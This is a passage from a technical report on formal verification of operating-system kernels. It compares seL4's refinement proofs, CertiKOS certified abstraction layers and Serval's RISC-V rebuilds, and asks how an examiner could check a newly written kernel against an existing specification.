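- **Write a new middle model.** The author is free to choose one, since it does not appear in the final theorem. The Haskell prototype took the seL4 team two person-years, but that included designing the kernel.
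- **Go straight from C to the abstract specification.** This saves writing a model, but the author must then prove the invariants about data structures on C code, which is slower work.
- **Refine seL4's design specification.** This would keep the whole first refinement. However, the author would have to show that every state of the new tree represents a valid state of seL4's linked list, and that every operation has the same effect on that list. Since the new tree is closer to the abstract tree than to the list, this is probably a detour.

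A new middle model would probably take the least work of the three, since Klein et al. found seL4's design specification more convenient and efficient to reason about than C.

The seL4 team estimates that a similar verification of a new kernel, using the same methods, would take 6 person-years instead of 11. The child-pointer kernel could take less because its author inherits the abstract invariants. But the seL4 team could change the specifications as well as the kernel. During the C proof, it made 44 changes to the two specifications just to simplify the proof, and another 34 to expose implementation limits, such as the maximum size of address-space identifiers. An outsider who runs into a similar limit has to change the kernel, because the specification is fixed.

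### New C code for the same design

Anyone rewriting the kernel in C keeps the first refinement proof but has to redo the second, which originally took just under three person-years. How much work the new proof takes depends on how closely the new code follows the design specification.

seL4 itself contains a piece of C code that doesn't follow it. The *fast path* is a separately written, hand-tuned version of the two most common message-passing calls. It handles only the simple case, in which a thread is already waiting for the message and the message fits in registers. In any other case, it hands over to the ordinary code.

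One of these calls sends a reply and then waits for the next request. The ordinary code finishes the reply before it looks up the capability for the wait, but the fast path does all its lookups and checks first. To show that this is safe, the verification engineer had to prove that sending the reply cannot change the result of the later lookup. The fast path also writes to memory in a different order, so the proof splits each version into three parts, which work on the threads' registers, the scheduler's data and everything else, and shows that each part matches its counterpart in the other version.

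The engineer wrote a small design specification for the fast path, proved that the C code refines it, and then proved that this new specification refines the existing one. This took 5 person-months and 5,913 lines of proof for 287 lines of C. The proof exposed a few defects in rare cases. Adding checks to fix them raised the time to send a message from 224 to 259 processor cycles, and later optimisation reduced it to 227.

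Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part of the original kernel at 7,500 lines of C. If all of it had taken as much work per line as the fast path, the C proof would have taken about 11 person-years instead of three. That is probably too pessimistic for a rewrite, since the fast path is unusually dense and some of the five months went into extending the proof framework. Still, it suggests that keeping the data structures is not enough to make the C proof easy, because the order of operations and the division into functions also affect the effort.

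Both C candidates also have to stay within the subset of C that seL4's tools can translate into Isabelle. The subset excludes goto, union types, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable. The seL4 programmers knew these rules when they wrote the kernel. An outsider who didn't know them would have to rewrite some code or extend the tools.

### What changes to seL4 have cost

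The seL4 team has changed its own kernel many times and repaired the proofs afterwards. Klein et al. give figures for several changes:

| Change | Extent | Proof effort |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day of programming | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | A day of design and programming | Under a week |
| New rule for the scheduler's queues | Almost every use of the scheduler | 9 person-months |
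| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

The size of a code change is a poor guide to the proof effort it requires. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 was a small change, but it took 17% of the original proof effort. Reply capabilities are single-use tokens that let a server answer a request. The kernel creates one whenever a thread makes a request and deletes it after use. Before this change, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only in a few carefully controlled places, and many invariants relied on this. Some of the conditions for creating and deleting them safely were false in the new places, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

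The scheduler change is the closest to what the child-pointer kernel does. Originally, a thread that blocked while waiting for a message stayed in the queue of ready threads, because it would probably wake up soon. The scheduler removed blocked threads when it came across them, and in the worst case it had to remove every thread in the system. Under the new rule, the queue contains only threads that can run. The 2009 abstract specification permits both versions, but the new rule broke several invariants and required a new kernel-wide invariant.

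Changing the derivation tree would probably take more than nine months, since creating, copying, moving and deleting capabilities all depend on it. A local change is much easier. For example, the team added a bitmap that records which priorities have waiting threads and expected its proof to be straightforward, though as of 2014 they had not yet done it.

The way engineers set up a proof also affects how much breaks. Researchers at UNSW Sydney are adding *time protection* to seL4, which is meant to stop programs from learning secrets from how long operations take. This broke the existing correctness proofs in many places. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) reports that the group removed the main cause of these breakages by rethinking how to verify one key part of time protection down to the C code.

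### Ports to new processors

Porting seL4 to another processor architecture keeps most of its C code and data structures but replaces the code for page tables and other hardware features. It also changes the corresponding parts of both specifications, so it affects every level of the stack. A Proofcraft roadmap for 64-bit Arm lists the invariants, both refinements, and the binary, security and initialisation proofs.

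In a comment under *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, estimated that the remaining correctness proof for 64-bit Arm would take a few person-years of highly specialised work. Proofcraft announced the finished proof at the 2024 seL4 Summit. By the 2026 summit, it had also extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm, which required new techniques because the registers of virtual processors and floating-point units can still hold one program's data after the kernel switches to another.

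A candidate's author would avoid part of this work if the examiner picks an architecture whose proofs are complete, because the abstract invariants and security proofs already exist. But the ports show that an expert team can need years to repair the proofs even when most of the code stays the same.

Some of the proofs' dependence on detail was unnecessary. Until recently, they relied on constants that differ between circuit boards, such as device memory addresses, and even simple changes needed a proof expert. The proofs covered only 5 of the 29 boards seL4 supported. At the seL4 Summit (2025), Gerwin Klein reported that more general proofs had raised the share of verified Arm boards from 13% to 90% within a year, and that one new board had needed no proof work. Generalising over a data structure is much harder than generalising over a constant, because the structure determines which invariants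 the proof needs.

### From C to machine code

The C proof does not cover compiler mistakes. To catch these, seL4 uses *translation validation*, in which a tool compares the C code with the compiled machine code after each compilation. Spinale (2025) describes how this works in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*.

The tool translates each C function and its machine-code counterpart into graphs of simple steps. It then uses an automatic solver to search for a case in which both start with the same inputs and memory, the C function runs without error, and the results differ. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the machine code is correct for that function. For loops with no fixed bound, the tool must also find a relation between the variables in the C loop and those in the machine-code loop, and prove it by induction.

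Because the comparison is automatic, the developers of both C candidates could in principle run the tool on their own code. They would need to finish the C proof first, because the tool assumes that the C function commits no error, and the C proof guarantees this.

In 2014, at a moderate level of compiler optimisation, the tool could handle all the originally verified functions except those that access the hardware directly. At the higher level that seL4 normally uses, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. By September 2025, it had fallen behind changes in seL4 and the GCC compiler, and Spinale was rebuilding it.

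A verified compiler such as CompCert is not a simple alternative, because its proof uses a different logic and a different formal account of C from seL4's. For example, seL4 casts integers to pointers, which CompCert's account does not allow. When the team first compiled seL4 with CompCert, the kernel crashed because its linker script relied on GCC-specific behavior.

### What another language adds

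For the Rust kernel, somebody has to replace the tools as well as the proof. About 9 of the 20 person-years behind the original correctness proof went into frameworks, libraries and other tools. Many of these do not depend on C, but a proof about Rust source code would need at least three new parts:

- a formal semantics, which defines what each Rust construct does, including the *unsafe* code that a kernel needs for direct access to memory
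- a translator from Rust into Isabelle
- rules for proving that a Rust function refines its counterpart in a specification

The new kernel's developer could reuse some of seL4's C tools. seL4's translator turns C into SIMPL, a small generic language inside Isabelle that has assignments, loops and function calls but leaves its users to define expressions and memory. Winwood and colleagues defined these for C, and somebody could do the same for Rust.

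Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors, but it would probably save little of this work. Klein et al. say that a type-safe language could cover part of two groups of invariants: that objects do not overlap, and that references point to objects of the right type. Most of these took little effort to prove, and Isabelle proved many of them automatically. The hard cases were deleting objects and turning memory from one type into another, which would probably require unsafe code in Rust. Most of the effort went into invariants about how seL4's algorithms work, which Rust's type system does not check.

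The Rust kernel's author could avoid needing a semantics for Rust. The translation tool compares machine code with a formal model of the C program, and Klein et al. point out that it does not matter where this model comes from; the team could have written it by hand, in a form that looks nothing like the C code. The Rust kernel's author could therefore write such a model, prove with the existing framework that it refines the specification, and use the tool to check the compiled kernel against it.

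The main difficulty is that the tool compares one function at a time and relies on C's standard rules for passing arguments. Rust does not guarantee that ordinary functions follow these rules, and its compiler often merges small functions into larger ones. The author could make the compiler use the C rules and keep functions separate, but this would make the kernel slower.

The author could also prove everything directly about the machine code, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6. The proof then has to deal with registers and stack layout, and a new compiler version can break it. But an examiner would need only one model of the processor, rather than a trusted semantics for every language that candidates use.

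## Do CertiKOS layer interfaces hide the implementation better?

If a candidate kernel changes one of seL4's data structures, the proofs on both sides of the design specification no longer apply to it. CertiKOS uses dozens of small steps instead of that single middle specification, so a similar change might invalidate only the steps that involve the changed structure. CertiKOS's specifications might also be easier to meet, because the Yale group designed its layer interfaces to hide the code beneath them.

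### Certified layers

Gu and colleagues define a *certified layer* as a triple (L1, M, L2) together with a machine-checked proof. L1 is the interface below, M is the code, and L2 is the interface that M provides to the level above. The proof shows that M, running on L1, implements L2.

Each interface works like a small programming language. A client program P for L2 is ordinary C or assembly that can also call L2's operations. Linking P with M gives a larger program, M(P), that needs only L1. The proof has to establish that

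for every client program P:  M(P) running on L1  ⊑  P running on L2

The symbol ⊑ stands for refinement. If P never gets stuck on L2, M(P) must never get stuck on L1. If M(P) stops with some return code, P on L2 must stop with the same code, and if M(P) runs forever, so must P. The Coq version also compares input and output. The condition is called *contextual refinement* because it covers every client, which can be a user program or the rest of the kernel.

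Under this condition, L2's abstract state matters only through its effect on what P does, so a candidate for a CertiKOS interface only has to return the right results. seL4's current theorem, by contrast, makes the whole abstract state observable.

Layers stack. Write L1 ⊢R M : L2 when M implements L2 on top of L1, with R as the state relation. Then

L1 ⊢R M : L2  and  L2 ⊢S N : L3  ⟹  L1 ⊢R∘S M ⊕ N : L3

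where M ⊕ N is the two pieces of code linked together. Repeating this step produces one certified layer for the whole kernel, with a model of the processor at the bottom and the system calls at the top.

### Implementation independence

Many specifications leave out information a client needs. Suppose a specification for a factorial function requires only that the answer be right if the function returns. An implementation that computes the factorial satisfies it, but so does one that loops forever, so nobody can tell from the specification whether a program that calls the function will finish. Gu and colleagues call such specifications shallow. A deep specification rules out such differences between implementations, a property called *implementation independence*.

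CertiKOS layer interfaces hide the implementation by making every operation deterministic, apart from input that arrives from outside. Suppose M1 and M2 both implement a deterministic interface L2, and P is a client that never gets stuck on L2. P then has exactly one behaviour on L2. M1(P) must have some behaviour, and it must be one that P has on L2, so it is that one. The same is true of M2(P), so P behaves the same on both implementations.

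Determinism also makes the proofs easier. The forward simulation described earlier starts from a step of the code and requires a matching step of the specification. The CertiKOS proofs go the other way, from a step of the specification to matching steps of the code. This is usually easier to prove, and it is enough when the code is deterministic, because the code then has only one possible behavior, so proving that it can match the specification proves that it always does.

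The reverse method fails for a specification that leaves a choice open. In the toy kernel with pages 1, 4 and 6 free, the author would have to show that the list program can return each of them, but it can return only page 6. The group's proof method therefore favours specifications that leave no choice open.

### The thread queue

Gu and colleagues' main example is a set of queues in which threads wait. The C code has 64 control blocks, one per thread, and 64 queues. Each block holds its thread's state and prev and next pointers to its neighbours in a queue. Each queue has a head and a tail pointer. To dequeue a thread, the code takes the head block, makes the following block the new head and clears the new head's prev pointer.

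Two interfaces describe this code. The lower one copies the pointers into its abstract state as integer indices, and its dequeue operation follows the C almost line by line. In the higher one, a control block holds only the thread's state, and a queue is a plain list of thread numbers. If threads 5, 9 and 2 are waiting, the two abstract states are

lower:  head = 5, tail = 2;  5: next 9;  9: prev 5, next 2;  2: prev 9

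higher:  [5, 9, 2]

After one dequeue, the higher state is [9, 2]. In the lower state the head is 9, but thread 5 still has its old next pointer, because the C code never clears it. Proving the C code correct directly against the list would be hard, so the proof uses the lower interface as an intermediate step.

Suppose a candidate uses a *ring buffer*. Each queue is an array of 64 slots with two counters. c1 marks the next thread to leave, c2 marks the next free slot, and both go back to 0 after 63. Threads 5, 9 and 2 occupy slots 0 to 2, with c1 = 0 and c2 = 3. To dequeue, the code reads slot 0 and sets c1 to 1.

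This module satisfies the higher interface because the slots from c1 up to c2 contain the list in order. The author needs an invariant that a queue never holds more than 64 entries, which is true as long as no thread is in a queue twice. With four-byte slots, the 64 buffers use 16 kilobytes, compared with about 1 kilobyte for the original pointers, but the interface sets no limit on memory.

When c1 = c2, the buffer could be either empty or full. *Refinement-Based Game Semantics for Certified Abstraction Layers* (Koenig and Shao, 2020) uses a ring buffer as its running example. Its interface gives no result for removing from an empty queue or adding to a full one, so a correct client never does either. *Unifying Compositional Verification and Certified Compilation with a Three-Dimensional Refinement Algebra* (Zhang, Koenig and colleagues, 2025) verifies a C version, using a state relation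 that matches equal counters with both an empty list and a full one. seL4's current theorem would not allow this, because each state of the code may represent only one abstract state.

The higher thread-queue interface also gives no result for an empty queue, so the plain ring buffer passes. The lower interface returns 0 in that case, and a later version of the list interface returns −1. To satisfy either rule, the candidate would also have to store the queue's length and return the specified value.

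The ring buffer can satisfy the lower interface if clients can only add and remove threads, because they then never read the pointers. The state relation can pair a buffer with every arrangement of pointers that represents the same list, including any leftover pointer values. This is harmless implementation bias, as in Jones's queue. However, CertiKOS usually introduces a data structure together with operations that read and write its fields. If a client can set a thread's next pointer to any value and read it back, the ring buffer fails because it has nowhere to keep that value.

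The higher interface would also accept a singly linked list, or any other structure that keeps threads in order of arrival. It would reject a queue that puts urgent threads first. Modeling the queue as a plain list hides how the kernel stores it but still fixes which thread leaves next.

An examiner could even drop the abstract state and define an interface only by the exchanges it permits, such as "add 5, add 9, remove: 5". Shao, Koenig, Stefanesco and co-authors give a model of layers that works this way, and argue that earlier layers can be combined only in limited ways because their state is not hidden. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for sequential code: two modules that store their data differently but always give matching answers become formally equal once their state is hidden.

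### Replacing one module

The stacking rule makes it possible to replace M without touching the code above it. If a new module M′ also implements L2 on L1, perhaps with a different state relation R′, then

L1 ⊢R′ M′ : L2  and  L2 ⊢S N : L3  ⟹  L1 ⊢R′∘S M′ ⊕ N : L3

The proof about N never mentions M, so it carries over unchanged.

Five consecutive interfaces in the 37-layer kernel appear, judging by their names, to deal with control blocks and thread queues. The top one, PAbQueue, presumably represents a queue as a plain list. An author who switched to ring buffers could prove the new module directly against PAbQueue or add other interfaces in between. The 13 interfaces below and the 19 above would stay the same.

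There are some limits:

- **Shared data.** Functions that use the same data structure have to change together, because modules at the same level combine only if they use the same state relation.
- **Initialisation.** Each layer's start-up code calls that of the layer below, so the new module needs start-up code that meets the old specification.
- **Access from above.** No client may bypass an interface. If the scheduler could use the list and also write to next pointers directly, it could break the list's invariants. CertiKOS prevents this by giving each client only one view of the state.

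A change to an interface, however, can spread to the layers above it. When Gu and colleagues added a new kind of thread at the process-management level in one of their four kernel variants, they had to extend every layer from there up to the system calls. This took only half a person-month because most of the new proofs were simple equalities. They added support for virtual machines in 1.5 person-months by inserting nine layers between process management and interrupt handling.

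These figures come from the people who designed the layers. An outsider would also have to learn the interfaces and the Coq libraries, and the candidate's modules might divide the work differently from the CertiKOS layers.

### Which of the 37 interfaces could be a target?

The interfaces fall into six groups. The last column gives the most natural use of each group's top interface in grading.

| Group, from the bottom | Interfaces | Top interface | What it could grade |
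|---|---|---|---|
| Physical memory | 4 | MAT | A page allocator |
| Virtual memory | 7 | MPMap | A page-table module |
| Threads | 10 | PThread | A thread module |
| Processes | 4 | PProc | An embedded kernel without user mode |
| Virtual machines | 9 | VVM | A virtualisation module |
| Interrupts and system calls | 3 | TSysCall | A complete kernel |

Most of the other interfaces are poor targets. Eight have names that end in "Intro", and each seems to introduce one data structure, much like the lower thread-queue interface. There would be no reason for a candidate kernel to meet them unless it already shared most of the original design.

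A kernel with its own decomposition should target TSysCall. PProc, the process management layer, is a reasonable target for a smaller kernel, because the CertiKOS group made it the top layer of its embedded variant by removing the 12 layers above it. The operations at that layer needed no new specifications, although the group also dropped the ones that mention page tables.

An author who targets only the top interface gives up the proofs for the layers in between, which are hard to do without. One call made by the page-fault handler, from proc_exit to ikern_set, crosses more than 20 layers, and Gu and colleagues consider it infeasible to relate two such different abstract states directly. The author would have to build another series of intermediate interfaces, though they could be placed anywhere. For comparison, the basic kernel took the Yale group 9.5 person-months to plan and develop,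 plus two for linking and code extraction.

The top interface is not neutral between designs either. Gu and colleagues report that in mC2, the later multicore kernel, it has 29 calls, 15 of which control virtual machines. Several of those 15, such as the calls to read and write model-specific registers, only make sense on an x86 processor. A kernel that gave guests the same service through a different set of calls would fail.

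### The cost of determinism

The toy kernel's "lowest free page" rule also appears in a real kernel, in CertiKOS's physical-memory layers. The C function palloc scans the allocation table from the bottom and takes the first free page. Its specification requires that the returned page be free and that every page below it be in use. The toy kernel's list program would fail this specification too.

This rule may not matter at the system-call level. User programs use virtual addresses, which the page tables translate into physical ones, so a program normally cannot tell which physical page it received. A candidate that hands out the highest free page could still meet TSysCall. The proof would need a state relation that maps physical pages in the candidate to their counterparts in the specification. The usual CertiKOS relations would not work because they require the memory contents to match.

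Other implementation choices remain visible in the top layer's interface. A program can observe which thread runs after it gives up the processor and which number a new process receives. The numbering rule comes up again in the RISC-V rebuild of CertiKOS. Implementation independence gives clients certainty about this behavior, so an implementation must copy every such choice, even if users would be equally happy with another.

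Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a deep specification does not strictly have to be deterministic. It could leave a choice open as long as no complete program can detect the result, but they left such specifications to future work. The physical page number looks like a good example of such a choice.

Koenig and Shao supply the missing logic. In the original layers, each operation has at most one outcome. They add a *demonic choice*, written C1 ⊓ C2, which an implementation satisfies if it refines either C1 or C2. With pages 1, 4 and 6 free, an allocator could then have the specification

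return 1  ⊓  return 4  ⊓  return 6

Both toy programs would pass. The name comes from the client's point of view, because the client must cope with whichever option a hostile demon picks. An examiner could use ⊓ for choices that users don't care about and keep fixed outcomes for the rest. But somebody would have to rewrite the CertiKOS interfaces in this form, and any proof that relied on the old fixed choice, such as a proof about a client of palloc, might then need repair.

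### The machine model and the compiler

The bottom interface is the machine model. For mC2 it takes 943 lines of Coq, about twice as many as the specification of the system calls, and the examiner has to trust both. The model covers a small part of the x86 architecture. It cannot express the boot loader, the code that loads program files, or a disk driver, so those parts of mC2 have no proof. An examiner would have to decide whether a candidate may leave out the same parts.

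The model also restricts the candidate's design. It assumes all processors see shared-memory operations in a single order, which real x86 processors do not always guarantee. Gu and colleagues believe their proofs would still hold under a more realistic model, since their code protects shared data with locks, but they have not proved this. For a different architecture, the examiner would need a new model, and any assembly code would need new proofs.

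The final theorem is about assembly code, so in principle the examiner need not trust a C compiler, but the candidate's author would depend heavily on one. The Yale group wrote most of its kernel in ClightX, a variant of C, and compiled it with CompCertX, a modified version of CompCert. CompCert's original theorem covers only complete programs. A layer is a fragment that unknown code will call, so the group had to change the compiler's correctness proofs to work function by function.

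CompCertX automatically carries the proofs down to assembly for a candidate written in ClightX. However, ClightX has restrictions. For example, a function may not modify local variables on the stack that belong to a function in another layer.

A kernel in Rust, or in C compiled with GCC, fits less easily. The theorem uses an assembly language, LAsm, that gives each function's stack frame a separate block of memory and keeps the return address in a register that does not exist in hardware. Ordinary compilers assume one continuous stack. The kernel's author would have to translate their compiler's output into LAsm and justify the translation, or the examiner would have to provide a lower-level machine model. Even for CompCertX, the last step from assembly to machine code has no proof.

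Zhang and colleagues have since removed part of this dependence. They rebuild the theory of layers on CompCertO, a version of CompCert designed for separate modules, without adapting the compiler to layers. The layer theory takes fewer than 1,000 lines of Coq, but it does not cover concurrency, so it cannot yet replace the tools behind mC2.

### Several processors at once

*CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to several processors with mC2. *Certified Concurrent Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2018) set out the full theory.

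With several processors, another processor can change a queue between two steps of the code that uses it. The interfaces therefore record each operation on shared data as an *event* in a global log and calculate the current state by replaying the log. If the logged events add threads 2, 3 and 5 to a queue, replaying them gives the list [2, 3, 5], and the next dequeue returns 2.

Events from other processors and threads come from an *environment context*, a function that takes the log so far and returns their next events and the scheduler's decisions. Once the environment context is fixed, the thread under study runs deterministically, so we can verify its code almost as if nothing else were running. The proof must hold for every environment context that meets certain conditions, such as that other processors eventually release their locks.

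The author then has to combine the threads' separate proofs into one, using a composition rule that requires each thread to guarantee what the others assume about it. Further theorems link the threads on one processor to the real scheduling code, and the processors to hardware that can interleave their instructions in any order. Sequential layers that use only private data can move into the concurrent kernel unchanged.

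Locks are the clearest example of a module replacement that the group carried out. With a *ticket lock*, a processor takes the next number and waits until a "now serving" counter reaches it. With an *MCS lock*, the waiting processors form a linked list. The 2018 paper reports 74 lines of source code for the ticket lock and 287 for the MCS lock, yet both meet the same interface of two operations, acquire and release. The kernel can use either lock without changing the proofs of the layers above. The same group wrote both locks and the interface, so this is weaker evidence than a lock written by an outsider would be.

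The interface also caught a serious mistake. In the group's first ticket lock, a processor waited while the "now serving" number was less than its ticket, when it should have waited while the two were different. The code passed every test, but ticket numbers return to 0 after 2³² − 1, and a processor that drew ticket 0 would have taken the lock immediately, even if another processor held it.

The lock interface is looser than the sequential ones. It records when a processor gets the lock but not when the processor started waiting, so it does not seem to require first come, first served. A lock that sometimes let a later arrival go first could probably pass, as long as every processor eventually got its turn. Two correct locks could then produce different results from the same hardware timing. The soundness theorem guarantees only that each log the implementation produces corresponds to some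 log that the interface allows. This gives a candidate more freedom, but it also brings back the kind of open choice that seL4's developers removed to protect confidentiality.

An examiner would have to read the concurrent theorem more carefully than the sequential one. In the 2018 version, it has the form

for every client P and every log l of M(P) on L1, there is a log l′ of P on L2 such that l R l′

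Here R relates the detailed events of the lower level to the simpler events of the level above. For the ticket lock, it matches "acquire" with the moment when a processor takes the lock, and it drops the events for drawing a ticket and checking the counter. Since R is part of the statement, a candidate's author could weaken the test by choosing an R that drops too much. For example, if R dropped the characters that the kernel sends to the console, a kernel that printed the wrong text could pass. The examiner would have to fix R for every event that matters outside the kernel and let the author choose it only for the rest.

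## What happened when verified kernels were rebuilt?

The nearest precedent for checking new code against an old kernel specification is Serval, a project from the University of Washington. *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) reports rebuilding two verified systems for RISC-V processors and using a solver to check the finished machine code. One was a single-processor version of CertiKOS, which a Yale group had verified for x86 in Coq. The other was Komodo, whose developers had verified it for ARM with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Vale, a tool for writing verified assembly code.

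Both systems are much smaller than seL4. Nelson and colleagues call them *security monitors*, programs that run in the most privileged mode and do little except isolate other programs from each other.

### From interpreter to verifier

Serval is a framework for building automatic verifiers. Its user writes an interpreter for a processor's instructions in a language called Rosette, and Rosette turns the interpreter into a verifier. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a program that replaces the number in register a0 by its sign and uses register a1 for scratch work:

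```
0: a1 ← 1 if a0 < 0, otherwise 0
1: if a1 ≠ 0, go to 4
2: a0 ← 1 if a0 > 0, otherwise 0
3: return
4: a0 ← −1
5: return
```

On ordinary numbers, the interpreter works as an emulator. If a0 starts at 42, it ends at 1. Rosette can also run the interpreter on a *symbolic value* X, which stands for every possible number. After instruction 0, a1 holds the expression "1 if X < 0, otherwise 0". At the end, a0 holds "−1 if X < 0, 1 if X > 0, otherwise 0". Serval passes this result and the specification to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here, the solver searches for an X on which the result and the specification differ. If it establishes that there is none, the program is correct for every input, without anyone having to write a proof.

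Branches make this difficult. After instruction 1, the address of the next instruction is an expression, "4 if X < 0, otherwise 2", and a naive verifier would try every instruction in the program as the next one. Serval follows addresses 4 and 2 separately and then merges the results. Without this and similar optimisations, the solver-based proofs of both rebuilt systems hit a two-hour time limit.

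For a real system, the developer supplies the abstract state, a functional specification f_spec that maps each state to the next, an *abstraction function* AF from the system's state to the abstract state, and a *representation invariant* RI that must hold before and after every call. If f_impl is the effect of running the machine code, Serval checks that for every state c

RI(c) ⟹ RI(f_impl(c))

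RI(c) ⟹ AF(f_impl(c)) = f_spec(AF(c))

This is a forward simulation in which the state relation is a function and the specification allows exactly one outcome. Like seL4's projection Π, AF has to reproduce the whole abstract state, and an examiner would have to inspect it.

Even the toy specification contains some coupling. Nelson and colleagues' first version requires a1 to end as 1 for negative inputs and 0 for all others, so a program that computed the right sign without setting a1 would fail. They point out that the specification could instead let a1 take any value.

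When a check fails, the solver produces a counterexample, which is more useful to an examiner than a rejected Isabelle proof. The examiner must still interpret it, because if the invariant is too weak, the counterexample may start from a state the system can never reach.

Serval automates verification, but only for a narrow class of systems. Every loop must have a fixed bound, the code must run on one core with interrupts off, and the specification can use only simple logic over finite data. Within these limits, the developer can write ordinary C and assembly and compile them with GCC. Serval checks the binary, so the developer doesn't have to trust the compiler, assembler or linker.

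The interpreter must be trusted because it is the machine model. The RISC-V version is 1,036 lines long. It can also run as an emulator, so Nelson and colleagues could try it on standard processor tests. They ran the same tests on other tools and on their hardware, and found two bugs in the emulator QEMU, one in a formal specification of RISC-V, and two in the processor they were using. One of the processor bugs let any program read the performance counters, through which programs could pass information to each other. The rebuilt monitors work around it by saving and restoring the counters at every switch. A proof over a perfect model of RISC-V would not have revealed this leak, so an examiner also has to check whether the chip matches the model.

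### CertiKOS on RISC-V

This version of CertiKOS runs a fixed rotation of processes that cannot communicate. Each process has a memory quota and can spend part of it on child processes. It has three calls: get_quota returns the caller's quota, spawn creates a child, and yield passes the processor to the next process. The table compares the original with the rebuilt version.

| Part | Original on x86 | Rebuilt on RISC-V |
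|---|---|---|
| get_quota and yield | As described above | Unchanged |
| Program loading | In the kernel, but outside the proof | In a library inside each process |
| Number of a new process | Computed by a fixed rule | Chosen by the parent |
| Memory isolation | Page tables | Physical memory protection |
| Process records | Several structures, spread over the layers | One array |
| Route from code to specification | 32 layers in Coq | One automatic check of the binary |
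| Compiler | CompCert | GCC |

The team moved program loading because the old specification was wrong about it. In the specification, loading a program file does nothing and uses no memory, but in the real kernel it uses part of the quota. If a program takes 5 pages of a 40-page quota, the specification still has 40 pages left, while the kernel has 35. The refinement proof did not reveal the mismatch because the Yale group trusted the loader and left it out. A candidate kernel with a verified loader could not meet such a specification, because any loader needs memory to hold the program.

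Nelson and colleagues made spawn create an almost empty process, which loads its own program through an unprivileged library. A bug in that library can harm only the process that uses it. They could have added the loader's memory use to the specification instead, but the file format is complicated.

The other change to spawn concerns process numbers. Each process owns a fixed range of N numbers for its children, and the old specification gives a new child the number

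N × pid + nr_children + 1

where pid is the parent's number and nr_children counts the children it has already created. If N is 3, process 1 owns the numbers 4, 5 and 6. A child that finds itself numbered 6 can infer that its parent already had two children, even if the parent wanted to keep that secret.

In the rebuilt version, the parent passes the child's number to spawn, and the call fails if the parent does not own that number. Ownership never changes, so the failure reveals nothing about other processes. This version is more secure than the original, but it would fail the original specification, which fixes both the form of the call and the resulting number. The original rule for choosing the number follows naturally from the deep-specification approach, in which a deterministic interface has to give the child some definite number.

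The team replaced page tables partly for convenience. On RISC-V, the most privileged software can define regions of physical memory (up to eight on the chip the team used) and set which kinds of access other software has to each. The rebuilt CertiKOS gives each process one contiguous region, as large as its quota, and lets the process manage its own page tables inside it. This made it easier to put the loader in a library. It did not reduce flexibility, because CertiKOS never takes memory back from a process.

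The array of process records is the only data structure change in the usual sense. The original kernel splits each process's information into small structures so that each layer can introduce a few fields. Serval has no layers, so the team could use one ordinary C structure per process.

### A different security theorem

The original CertiKOS has a proof of noninterference. Write s₁ ∼p s₂ if process p cannot tell the states s₁ and s₂ apart. The theorem is that for every action a of p,

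s₁ ∼p s₂ ⟹ step(s₁, a) ∼p step(s₂, a)

Here an "action" can be a single call or memory access by p, or a whole excursion in which p yields, other processes run for any number of steps, and control returns to p. Serval cannot express this theorem because an excursion has no maximum length.

However, the Yale group had derived the theorem from three properties of single steps, which Serval can express:

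1. If p takes a step from two states that look alike to it, the resulting states also look alike to it.
2. If another process takes a step, p sees no difference between the states before and after.
3. If control returns to p from two states that look alike to it, the resulting states also look alike to it.

The full theorem follows by induction on the length of the excursion. Nelson and colleagues proved the three properties and used them as the rebuilt kernel's security specification, but did not restate the full theorem in Serval.

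They also proved a second form of noninterference, which their group had developed for other systems. This form covers what a parent reveals to a new child, whereas the original theorem protects a process only once it exists. The original theorem therefore did not rule out the leak through process numbers, which the team found when they tried to prove the stricter form.

The following year, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the security theorems of eleven verified systems in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* and sorted them into four categories. The original CertiKOS and the rebuilt one are in different categories, and seL4 is in a third. seL4's theorem limits which data a process can infer, but does not necessarily hide that another process did something. An examiner who wants a candidate to have "the same security proof" as an existing kernel therefore has to specify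 the exact formula to be proved.

### Komodo on RISC-V

Komodo manages *enclaves*, programs whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The operating system calls Komodo to create an enclave, to add threads, page tables and data pages to it, to start it, and later to stop it and recover the memory.

Komodo's developers first wrote an unverified prototype in C, then a verified version in Vale's structured assembly language. Nelson and colleagues ported the C prototype because it was easier to understand and reuse, and the main file in the released Serval code is labeled as based on the original. They therefore verified code that had never had a proof, which makes Komodo the better analogy to grading an independently written kernel. However, the prototype's developers had the same design in mind when they wrote the specification.

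The port keeps the prototype's data structures and all code that does not depend on the processor, with these changes:

- **A new call.** RISC-V page tables have three levels where ARM's have two, so the port adds a call that creates a third-level table.
- **Different arguments.** The calls that map a page used to take a virtual address, and the monitor found the right table entry by itself. They now take the number of a third-level table and a position in it, which spares the monitor a longer search.
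- **Indices for pointers.** Records refer to a page by its number instead of its address. This was optional, but it removes the need for an invariant that every such address is properly aligned.
- **Different hardware protection.** Physical memory protection keeps the operating system out of enclave memory, while page tables that the monitor controls keep enclaves apart.

The port also lacks two features of the verified original, because the prototype never had them. One is attestation, which lets an enclave prove to an outsider what code it is running. The other lets enclaves change their memory allocation as they run.

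Komodo's noninterference theorem also used actions of unlimited length, but this time there were no single-step properties to reuse. Nelson and colleagues proved their own form of noninterference instead, and found the two hard to compare. For example, suppose the operating system could overwrite an enclave's memory with zeros. Komodo's theorem allows this, because two states that looked alike to the enclave beforehand would still look alike once both contained zeros. The new theorem forbids it, because the operating system has changed what the enclave sees. (Komodo's functional specification rules out such a call anyway.) They add that Komodo's theorem may exclude some bugs that the new one permits.

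### Four weeks each

Each port took roughly four person-weeks, including verification. The times below are from a desktop computer.

| | CertiKOS port | Komodo port |
|---|---|---|
| C and assembly code | 1,988 lines | 2,310 lines |
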